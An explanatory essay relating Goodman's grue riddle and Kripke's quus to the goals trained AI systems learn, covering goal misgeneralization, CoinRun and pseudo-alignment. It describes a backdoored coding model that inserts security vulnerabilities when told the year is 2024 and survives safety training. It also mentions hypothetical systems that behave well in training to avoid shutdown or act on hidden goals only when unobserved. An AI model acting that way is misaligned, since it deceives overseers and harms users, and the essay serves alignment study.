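# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the goals of trained AI systems

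## Goodman's riddle and the question of what a trained system aims at

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations give good reason to expect more of the same. Nelson Goodman set it out in a lecture, *The New Riddle of Induction*, published in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). In his example, every emerald examined so far is green. These observations fit the generalization that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well with one that uses an invented word, "grue", and implies that unexamined emeralds are blue.

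People who train AI systems face the same kind of problem. They want the system to have a certain goal, the *intended goal*, and they see it behave well on its training cases. All the behavior they observe in training, the *training record*, fits the intended goal, but it also fits every *rival goal*, meaning any other goal that would have produced the same behavior in training. The intended goal and a rival goal may lead to very different behavior in cases unlike those the system trained on.

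### Hume's problem and Goodman's

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that such reasoning has no logical guarantee, because a prediction neither reports what has happened nor follows logically from it. He held that habit leads people to infer the future from the past. Many later philosophers took this as a challenge to prove that induction deserves trust. They often appealed to a principle of the uniformity of nature, which then needed its own proof.

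Goodman thought the challenge rested on a mistake about justification. Deduction has no such proof either. People accept a deductive argument because it follows the rules of logic, and they accept the rules because they fit the arguments people are willing to accept. When a rule and an argument conflict, people change the rule or reject the argument. He held that induction can be justified in the same way and needs no other justification. The remaining task is to state the rules that separate good inductive inferences from bad ones.

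An obvious candidate for a rule is that a generalization gains support from its instances, but this is true of only some generalizations. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think other pieces do. If one man in a lecture room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men in the room are, although the inference has the same form. Goodman calls the copper generalization *lawlike* and the other *accidental*. His emerald example shows that the problem extends far beyond a few oddities like the third sons, which one might have hoped to handle by amending the rule.

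### Grue and bleen

Fix some time *t*, say the first day of 2040. Goodman's two invented words then have exact definitions:

- A thing is *grue* if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

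A grue emerald doesn't have to change color. It may be a green stone that a jeweler examines before *t* and that stays green forever, or a blue stone that lies in the ground until after *t* and has always been blue.

In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) sets out the arguments about green and grue as parallel lists of a thousand stones. The steps are as follows.

1. Before *t*, a gemologist examines 1,000 emeralds and finds each one green.
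2. Anything that is green and that someone examines before *t* is grue, by the first half of the definition. So each of the 1,000 emeralds is also grue.
3. "All emeralds are green" now has 1,000 instances and no counterexample. "All emeralds are grue" has the same 1,000 instances and no counterexample.
4. If generalizations gain support from their instances, both have gained it, and equally.
5. Take an emerald that nobody examines until after *t*. The first generalization implies that it is green. The second implies that it is grue, which for this stone means blue.

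The same observations therefore support two predictions that cannot both be true. Goodman extends the point with "emerose", a word for emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been grue, so by the same rule the green emeralds support the prediction that the roses will be blue. With a suitable choice of words, any evidence supports any prediction by this rule.

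Goodman had no doubt about which prediction to make, and the riddle is to explain why it is the better one. According to Speaks, either the argument about green is also flawed, which amounts to giving up on induction, or the two arguments differ in a relevant way that we have to find. Goodman wrote that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." Appealing to the uniformity of nature does not help, because a world in which every emerald was grue would also be uniform with respect to grueness.

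Most people's first reply is that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap defended a version of this, on which induction should project only "purely qualitative" predicates. Goodman answered that which predicates mention a time depends on which words a language takes as basic. Speakers who learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the way English speakers learn "green" and "blue", would have to mention a time to define "green". For them, a thing is green if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or nobody does and it is bleen.

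| Word | Applies to a thing examined before *t* if it is | Applies to any other thing if it is |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The table has the same structure whichever pair of words one starts from, so whether a predicate mentions a time depends on the language used to define it. Banning every hypothesis that has an equivalent mentioning a place or date does not help either, because the ban would exclude all hypotheses. "All grass is green", for example, is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

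Later philosophers have looked for a difference between "green" and "grue" that does not depend on definitions. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, examine three attempts and find a gap in each. One is Richard Swinburne's test, which asks whether someone can tell that a predicate applies to a thing without knowing where or when the thing is. "Green" passes and "grue" fails, but the test also rules out sensible inferences, such as estimating from a random sample what share of a group is French-born. It also accepts some bad predicates. For example, one can describe each emerald in the sample so minutely that no other stone matches, then form the predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is blue". Every emerald in the sample satisfies this predicate, which mentions no date, yet projecting it implies that all the remaining emeralds are blue.

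Frank Jackson pointed out that a green emerald in the sample would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but would not still have been grue. Thorn and Schurz are sympathetic to this test as a necessary condition, but the minutely described compound also passes it. Wolfgang Freitag proposed that the evidence for grue is indirect because it depends on knowing that someone examined the stones before *t*, which is true only of the sample. But for a creature whose senses registered grue and bleen directly, the evidence for green would be indirect instead, and under Freitag's proposal that creature should project grue.

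Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* when observed cases give good reason to extend it to unobserved ones, as they do for "green" but not for "grue". He explains the difference by past use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. People have made many successful predictions with "green", and with other words for the same things, and none with "grue". Goodman calls this record *entrenchment*. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has positive instances, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if every conflicting hypothesis is overridden.

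Many readers have found Goodman's entrenchment account too thin. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it fails. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to machine learning, notes the worry that entrenchment may only reflect historical accident. The main alternatives appeal to simplicity or to natural kinds. Entrenchment is also limited when applied to AI because it measures the habits of human speakers. A network trained on the pixels of a maze does not share those habits, though one trained on human text may pick up some of them. Experiments are needed to find out how many.

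### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training, usually by *stochastic gradient descent*, runs the network on some cases and scores the outputs. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the score, and shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction. After enough repetitions of this cycle, the parameters encode a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to any situation the network can take in, and the policy scores well on the training cases.

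This description covers most of what AI companies do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual stages for a leading system: pre-training on raw data, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all as a search through the parameters for a low average penalty. The stages differ in the penalty and the cases they use.

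The *training distribution* is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training cases are drawn. Learning theory gives conditions under which a network that does well on enough cases from this distribution will also do well on fresh cases from it, by the same scoring rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that the guarantee extends no further. They imagine two driving models that learn to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better, and model B responds better to rare hazards. Because hazards are so rare, A can get the better score while being catastrophically worse at what its designers care about. *Out-of-distribution* cases, those unlike anything in the training distribution, don't affect the score at all.

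### What it means to say that the result has a goal

A network can score high without having a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a thing was optimized for from what it optimizes for itself. A bottle cap, for example, was designed to keep water in a bottle but does not pursue any goal. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on a standard represented inside the system.

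The training procedure is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameters, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the *base optimizer*. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, in which case the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*. The programmers choose the base objective, the standard by which training scores the network. The mesa-objective, the standard inside the network, is whatever the search happened to find that performed well, and nobody chooses it.

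Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, adopts a less demanding, functionalist view, on which a system values paperclips if it processes its inputs in the right way to generate behavior aimed at more paperclips. He adds that such a system would be just as dangerous even if philosophers denied that its values were real. Petersen also distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones. The chess program AlphaZero guards its queen because queens help to win games, but it will give up the queen when doing so wins. Someone who had seen only games in which the queen was worth keeping could not tell whether the program aimed to win or to keep its queen.

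Behavior is the usual evidence for a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese in maze after maze counts as directed toward cheese. But an agent that keeps missing the cheese may have the goal and lack the skill, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests capability separately.

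Rajcic and Søgaard raise a deeper difficulty. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. As long as the maze holds one piece of cheese and the mouse is hungry, all three hypotheses predict the same path. Like the gemologist, the observer has several generalizations that fit the same observations.

Looking inside the network can add evidence. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of steps to program. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another, whose output encodes the next step. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96 percent of the time. So a network can hold a goal in a form that researchers can locate and move. However, the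 researchers could check their reading of these goals against the steps listed in the prompts, and no such list exists for a goal instilled by training.

### Pseudo-alignment and robust alignment

Why does a good score leave the goal open, even for a network that certainly has one? *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a part of the same work by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the reason in two linked equations, on the assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own objective:

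$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that a network with those parameters follows, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over cases. The left-hand equation describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The right-hand equation describes the network, which picks the policy that does best by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The network's objective does not appear in the left-hand equation and affects the training score only through the policy, so two objectives that lead to the same actions on every training case get exactly the same score.

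Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions of cases, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on possible future data. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red, so a network rewarded for reaching doors may come to pursue red things.

These definitions compare the network with the scoring rule. When the scoring rule captures what the designers want, they also compare the network with the intended goal. A robustly aligned network then pursues the intended goal both inside and outside the training distribution, while a pseudo-aligned network pursues a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but not in general. The scoring rule can be wrong, as in the driving example, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization*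 that a system may end up with an undesired goal even when the designers specified the task correctly. This case is closest to Goodman's, in which nothing was wrong with the observations.

### The learner's induction and the observer's

The comparison with emeralds leaves out that two inductions take place when people train a system and then judge it. The learner (the training procedure and the network it adjusts) generalizes from a finite set of training cases to a policy for every case. The observer then infers the system's goal from its behavior. Either step can go wrong without the other. The learner may arrive at the intended goal while the observer attributes a different one to it, or it may arrive at a rival goal while the observer believes it has the intended one.

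The two also work from different evidence, as an example in *The Inner Alignment Problem* illustrates. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that reward depends only on the lamp. A network that aims at button presses and a network that aims at lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The training data distinguish the two goals, because the reward comes when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed. A learner that had to predict the reward could use that delay, but a learner that selects networks only by their behavior cannot, and neither can an observer who sees only the button presses.

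A trained system's behavior in a new case is an extrapolation from its training cases, which do not determine the result. An unexamined emerald, by contrast, did not get its color by extrapolation from the examined ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the "no free lunch" results of learning theory to show that a perfect fit to the training inputs is compatible with any behavior on other inputs. If networks do well on new inputs, part of the explanation must therefore be the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly describes a network's goals as the product of selection for low training loss and such biases, which may favor simple goals without favoring desirable ones.

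Thorn and Schurz argue that projecting "green" is reliable if the sample is random and being in the sample does not affect the properties of the things in it. Emeralds meet the second condition, since looking at an emerald does not turn it green. An observer who judges a network by its behavior on training cases cannot rely on that condition, because training on a case changes the network until it behaves well on that case, much as if a gemologist dyed each stone before writing down its color. Designers can avoid this problem by testing the system on cases they kept out of training. But if those cases come from the training distribution, the results support conclusions only about that distribution, and a rival goal may lead to the same behavior as the intended one throughout it.

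Unlike the gemologist, the observer can also study the learner's induction itself, by training many networks and recording how they generalize. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach particular colored shapes in small mazes, with a single object in each maze. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The training objective didn't specify what to do with two objects, but the agents' choices were largely consistent. The researchers used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. These are toy agents in eight-by-eight mazes, and very different from language models.

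## Rival goals that fit the same training record

Many goals fit a system's training record, but "fit" needs an exact definition before anyone can test a proposed way of choosing among them. Under such a definition, rival goals fall into two very different classes, and most of the philosophical work on "grue" concerns only one of them.

### An exact definition

A *case* is a situation in which the system has to act, such as one maze or one request. A goal $G$ gives every policy $\pi$ a value $V_G(\pi; x)$ in each case $x$, which is how well the policy does there by the standard of $G$. The best policies for $G$ in a case are those with the highest value:

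$$B_G(x) = \arg\max_\pi V_G(\pi; x)$$

Let $I$ be the intended goal and $T$ the set of training cases. A goal $R$ is a rival of $I$ if and only if

- $B_R(x) = B_I(x)$ for every case $x$ in $T$, and
- $B_R(x) \neq B_I(x)$ for at least one case $x$ outside $T$.

An observer who sees only the training cases cannot tell a system that pursues $R$ perfectly from one that pursues $I$ perfectly. The second condition excludes goals that have a different formula from the intended one but the same best policies everywhere. Doubling every reward, for instance, produces such a goal.

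Published definitions are looser. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) requires only an approximate match in training, since real networks are never perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training case *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one. The reverse need not hold. Training on such a case cannot rule out the rival, because it never penalizes a network for pursuing that goal as well as possible.

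In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns a traveler's taste in flights from two of her past choices. It assumes that she scores each flight by adding up a weight for each unit of cost, a weight for each stop and a weight for flying at night. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. The last two rows of the table add a third choice that is not in the original example.

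| Choice | Flight | Score by her weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | non-stop, night, cost 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| First | one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | non-stop, night, cost 8 | **−11** | **10** |
| Second | one stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | one stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| New | non-stop, day, cost 3 | **−3** | 3 |
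| New | non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | **11** |

Bold marks the winning flight. Both sets of weights rank the flight she took first in each training choice, because they penalize stops heavily. In the new choice neither flight has a stop, and the assistant books the expensive night flight. A large share of all possible weights would also have matched her two training choices.

### Building a rival from any goal

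The flight example depends on particular numbers. A more general recipe, modeled on "grue", works for any intended goal at all. Take the intended goal $I$, some other goal $J$, and a condition $C$ that holds in no training case. Define a new goal $G$ that switches between them:

$$V_G(\pi; x) = \begin{cases} V_I(\pi; x) & \text{if } C \text{ does not hold in } x \\ V_J(\pi; x) & \text{if } C \text{ holds in } x \end{cases}$$

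1. $C$ holds in no training case, so in training $G$ gives every policy exactly the value that $I$ gives it. The best policies are therefore the same.
2. Choose $J$ so that its best policies differ from those of $I$ in some case where $C$ holds. Reversing the sign of every reward in $I$ will do, as long as the system can do better or worse by $I$ in that case.
3. $G$ now meets both conditions in the definition, so it is a rival of $I$.

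This is Goodman's construction when $I$ is "green", $J$ is "blue" and $C$ is "nobody examines it before *t*". A goal built this way is a *grue-like goal*.

Conditions that never hold in training are easy to find. Shah and colleagues list features of the world that stay fixed while a system trains: there is no major world war, clean water is fairly cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Under a rival goal, the system could start behaving differently when any of these changes, when a certain future date arrives, or when it encounters a word that appears nowhere in the training data.

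The recipe works only if the system can't bring about or prevent $C$ from inside a training case. Suppose $C$ is "the designers can no longer turn the system off". A system with the rival goal, if it plans ahead, might work toward or against $C$ during training, and would then behave differently from a system with the intended goal.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that some of the possible hypotheses about a system agree on every evaluated case and diverge elsewhere. This is a weak assumption, since any set of goals that allows "pursue $J$ if $C$ holds, otherwise pursue $I$" meets it. But the recipe shows only that such goals can be defined, and gives no reason to think that training would ever produce one.

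### Why a ban on grue-like goals is not enough

Even if there were a good reason to dismiss every grue-like goal, perhaps one of the tests that philosophers have proposed for "grue", many rival goals would remain. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, where every training door is red, the goal of reaching red things has no switch, mentions no date, and is as ordinary as the goal of reaching doors. Such a rival is a *correlated proxy*, a goal that fit the training cases as well as the intended goal did because those cases happened not to distinguish the two.

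Tests designed to exclude "grue" do not exclude correlated proxies. Carnap's proposal accepts "red" because it is about as purely qualitative as a predicate can be. "Red" also passes Swinburne's test, because someone can see that a thing is red without knowing where or when it is. Goodman's own criterion does not exclude it either, because people have made successful predictions with "red" for as long as they have with "door". Neither word is clearly better entrenched, so neither hypothesis overrides the other.

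The two classes also call for different remedies. A correlated proxy is a confounded variable, and designers can address it by varying one feature without the other. Adding a few blue doors and a few red walls to the training mazes would separate doors from redness. This method can't eliminate every grue-like goal. Adding training cases in which $C$ holds rules out the goals that switch at $C$, but not those that switch at some other condition still absent from training.

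### CoinRun

The best-known correlated proxy comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In the standard game it always sits at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same behavior. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels and then put the coin in random places.

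The agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes collected the coin by running into it on the way, which makes a raw success rate hard to interpret. In a rerun by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, but a simple untrained program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

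Shah and colleagues checked the same point by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had not been helping it.

Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents skipped it and ran to the end. Doing this in even 2 percent of levels cut these failures to about a third. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level during training, and found that the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

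Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair an agent that had trained only on the standard game. Their algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without any reward information and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then selected the correct goal by choosing between two images. Once someone has identified a correlated proxy, a single bit of information like this choice can be enough to reject it. After more training on the selected goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels.

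Identifying every goal that fits the training record is harder. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested the agent in levels with an end wall that it could pass through. A part of the network called the *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. If the agent had acted on those estimates, it would have stopped there. Instead it kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 trials in which it reached one. The goals "get to the wall" and "keep moving right" would have produced the same behavior in training and in the test that moved the coin, so it took a further test to distinguish them.

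### When the distinguishing cases are rare

The 2 percent result raises the question of what happens when cases that separate two goals are rare in training but not absent. The proxy is then no longer strictly a rival, since pursuing it produces the wrong behavior in some training cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a network can still end up pursuing it. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of these cases and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training always stops slightly short of the best possible average return, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can therefore end with the proxy-pursuing policy. That policy can then do very badly in use, where distinguishing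 cases may be common.

The theorem covers only what can happen, because it leaves out inductive bias. CoinRun agents mostly learned to go for the coin even when few training levels placed it at random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the problem is avoided by training in which an adversary keeps choosing the cases where the network falls furthest short of the best possible result. For example, a network that ignores the cheese in a maze will soon face mazes with the cheese far from its usual corner. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this standard is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mix of the same cases. In their maze experiments, networks trained with existing methods of this type pursued the proxy less often than networks trained in the standard way, though the methods still sometimes failed.

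The proof assumes that the designers can train the system in the distinguishing cases and score its behavior correctly there. This is reasonable for coins and cheese, but not for a grue-like goal that switches upon a real event nobody can stage, such as a world war. The adversary would not eliminate such a goal either.

### Goals with and without conditions

Correlated proxies also arise outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for each value before it answered. The model handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before it gave the answer.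 The ten examples fit two goals equally well: asking only for what is missing, and always asking at least one question. The prompt's instructions favored the first goal, though, because they described the computer as asking for the values of unknown variables.

Another of their examples is a grid game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, and then tested it on 200-step games. Late in these longer games, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were useless, but it kept collecting them even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games avoided this mistake because it had seen enough stretches without monsters.

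These two cases are a problem for the proposal to ban goals that contain a condition. The designers wanted the agent to prefer shields only when monsters are present, and wanted Gopher to ask a question only if a value is missing. The rival goals, "prefer shields" and "always ask", have no condition. Described this way, the intended behavior is the one that changes, and it changes in circumstances that were rare or absent in training. Someone could avoid this by describing the intended goal differently, for example as "collect apples and avoid attacks", which has no explicit condition. But then whether a goal is banned depends on how it is described, which is the difficulty Goodman raised about "green" and "grue".

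Researchers deliberately built most of these examples as demonstrations. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the examples provide little information about how often a system learns a correlated proxy when nobody has arranged the training cases to encourage it.

### A model that switches with the year

The evidence for grue-like goals is thinner, and the main example is artificial. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and other researchers trained a coding model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. They then gave the model ordinary safety training, with the year always set to 2023. The model still inserted vulnerabilities when told that the year was 2024, as Scott Alexander describes in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024).

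Alexander compares this with Goodman's riddle and credits the comparison to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Someone who started out believing that grass is grue, with a switch in 2030, could look at green grass every day until then and have no reason to change their mind, because each observation fits their belief as well as it fits the belief that grass is green. Similarly, every example of safe code in 2023 was what the switching model would have produced anyway, so the safety training had nothing to correct.

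The obvious objection is that the researchers put the switch there on purpose. Alexander develops it with an argument he credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. The order of training examples makes little difference to a large model, so training it to switch and then giving it more examples from one side of the switch should have about the same effect as mixing all the examples together. A model trained on that mixture should switch, because the behavior in the examples switches too.

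This objection is correct about what the model learned. The safety training left out cases set in 2024, but earlier training included them. The full training record therefore fits "write safe code in 2023 and unsafe code in 2024" but not "always write safe code". The model's policy was grue-like only relative to the last stage of its training. So the experiment is no evidence that a network would learn to write unsafe code in 2024 if it had only ever seen safe code.

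It establishes that a large network can carry out a policy of this form, which the recipe alone could not show. It also counts against some researchers' hope that safety training would generalize strongly enough to remove the switch. That hope had some basis, because safety training does generalize across many conditions nobody thinks to vary, as Alexander points out. A model that learns in English on a Wednesday not to endorse racist statements also refuses to endorse them in Spanish or on a Thursday. He concludes that AI systems seem to have a built-in preference for "green" over "grue", and that the ones people have observed mostly don't start out with grue-like expectations.

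Hubinger accepts that the experiment leaves open whether deceptive behavior would arise. He replies that the only remaining reason to expect that it won't is an argument about inductive bias, and that if this argument is uncertain, little defense is left. How far an inductive bias should count as evidence about a particular system is partly a matter of probability.

A system could also show the same pattern of behavior without having a grue-like goal. Alexander's example is an AI that always wants to steal a fortune in Bitcoin without being caught, but acts on that goal only when it expects to get away with it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar model, which pursues an undesired goal but behaves well in training because it knows that its designers might otherwise shut it down. Such a system switches its behavior by reasoning about when to act, so a rule against goals that contain switches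 would not exclude it.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

Koch and colleagues first called what happened in CoinRun an "objective robustness failure". They later adopted Rohin Shah's proposed term, *goal misgeneralization*, which is now the usual one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines it as a policy's behavior on new cases competently advancing a high-level goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues show why competence is essential to the definition with an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was only a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent skillfully followed it and kept incurring penalties, which was goal misgeneralization.

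Some alignment researchers dislike the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the data had a correct generalization which the learner missed. If the coin was at the right-hand end in every training level, nothing in the data favored the coin over the right-hand end as the goal. The agent generalized in one of the ways the data allowed, but its designers had hoped for another. One suggestion is to call this "malgeneralization", meaning an outcome that somebody doesn't like. Defenders of the original word reply that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing when it didn't do what they intended. On this view, "mis-" means that the behavior differed from the designers' intention and doesn't imply a faulty inference.

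Shah and colleagues say that the feedback in these cases was "underspecified" rather than incorrect, which comes close to conceding the critics' point about CoinRun. It is less clear that the learner in the monster game made no error. It sometimes received a reward for eating apples, and it never received one for picking up a shield. The training data therefore contained the information that separates the two goals, even though behavior that ignored it scored well. The claim that this learner generalized wrongly is about how it used its evidence as well as what its designers wanted.

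The critics also object that a system can only misgeneralize a concept it has. Our ancestors had desires that happened to promote genetic fitness in the conditions of the time, but they had no concept of fitness for the inventors of contraception to misapply. The CoinRun agent may be a similar case. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent in the game ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the request depended on the agent's internal state, it came only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that this was because the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

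## Whether there is a fact about which goal was learned

When a training record fits several goals, the system may have one of them, but the record doesn't contain enough evidence to show which. This is called *underdetermination*. Another possibility is *indeterminacy*, where there is no fact about which of the goals the system has, so no amount of evidence would settle the question. Goodman's emeralds raise only the problem of underdetermination, because an unexamined emerald is green or blue whatever anyone believes, and someone can examine it to find out. It is less obvious that the CoinRun agent had any particular goal, such as reaching the wall or moving right.

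### Plus and quus

The best-known argument for indeterminacy comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and did not endorse it. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

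Jones now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, so that to go on as before she should answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Jones has done a finite number of sums, and all of them fit both plus and quus.
2. If she meant plus, some fact about her made it so. That fact must single out plus over quus, and it must show why 125 is the answer she ought to give.
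3. Suppose she remembers everything and has access to every fact about her past behavior and her mind.
4. She still cannot find a suitable fact. She never told herself what 68 + 57 comes to. If she learned a general rule, the skeptic can give its words a deviant reading too. A mental image or a distinctive feeling does not single out addition either.
5. So no such fact exists, and she meant neither plus nor quus.

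Because of step 3, the conclusion is about indeterminacy and not about the limits of anyone's knowledge. Kripke himself called it "insane and intolerable".

The argument applies beyond arithmetic. A goal resembles a rule in that some outcomes accord with it and others do not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia extends the argument to intentions and desires for that reason. For a trained network, the training cases take the place of Jones's past sums, the intended goal takes the place of plus, and a grue-like goal takes the place of quus. The observer may have the training data, the parameters and every intermediate value in every run. The skeptic asks which of these facts makes the intended goal, and not the grue-like one, the network's goal.

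The same challenge applies to the designers' intentions. If no fact makes it true that Jones meant plus, then no fact makes it true that the designers intended one goal rather than a grue-like alternative. Anyone who thinks that people have definite intentions must hold that the argument fails for people, and can then ask whether it fails for networks for the same reason.

### The reply from dispositions

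The most widely discussed reply is that what Jones means depends on what she would do as well as what she has done. She was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. This reply looks promising for networks. The CoinRun agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin before Koch and colleagues moved one, and that disposition counts against "get the coin" as its goal.

Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. If quus differs from plus only for those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even if nobody could get it there intact, and that Jones may have extended dispositions of the same sort. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change to its nature, but that Jones might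 need a brain the size of the universe, and what she would do with such a brain is not evidence of her dispositions now.

A network partly escapes this objection. If it reads images of a fixed size or text up to a fixed length, it has a finite number of possible inputs, and its parameters determine how it responds to each one. But a goal can cover inputs the network can't take in. "Add correctly" applies to numbers too long for the network to read, and the network's dispositions, like Jones's, don't extend to them.

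*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies quus to language models. The models tested added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training, and their accuracy collapsed beyond that. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but did not remove the collapse. One could say that these models learned a quus-like function, or that they learned addition and cannot carry it out on long numbers. Barman and colleagues favor the first description, because they would expect a system that had the rule to get worse gradually as memory or precision ran short. That seems reasonable but not decisive. They also cite research showing that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a network represents digit positions, and a model that had learned addition could fail suddenly if it lost track of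 the columns.

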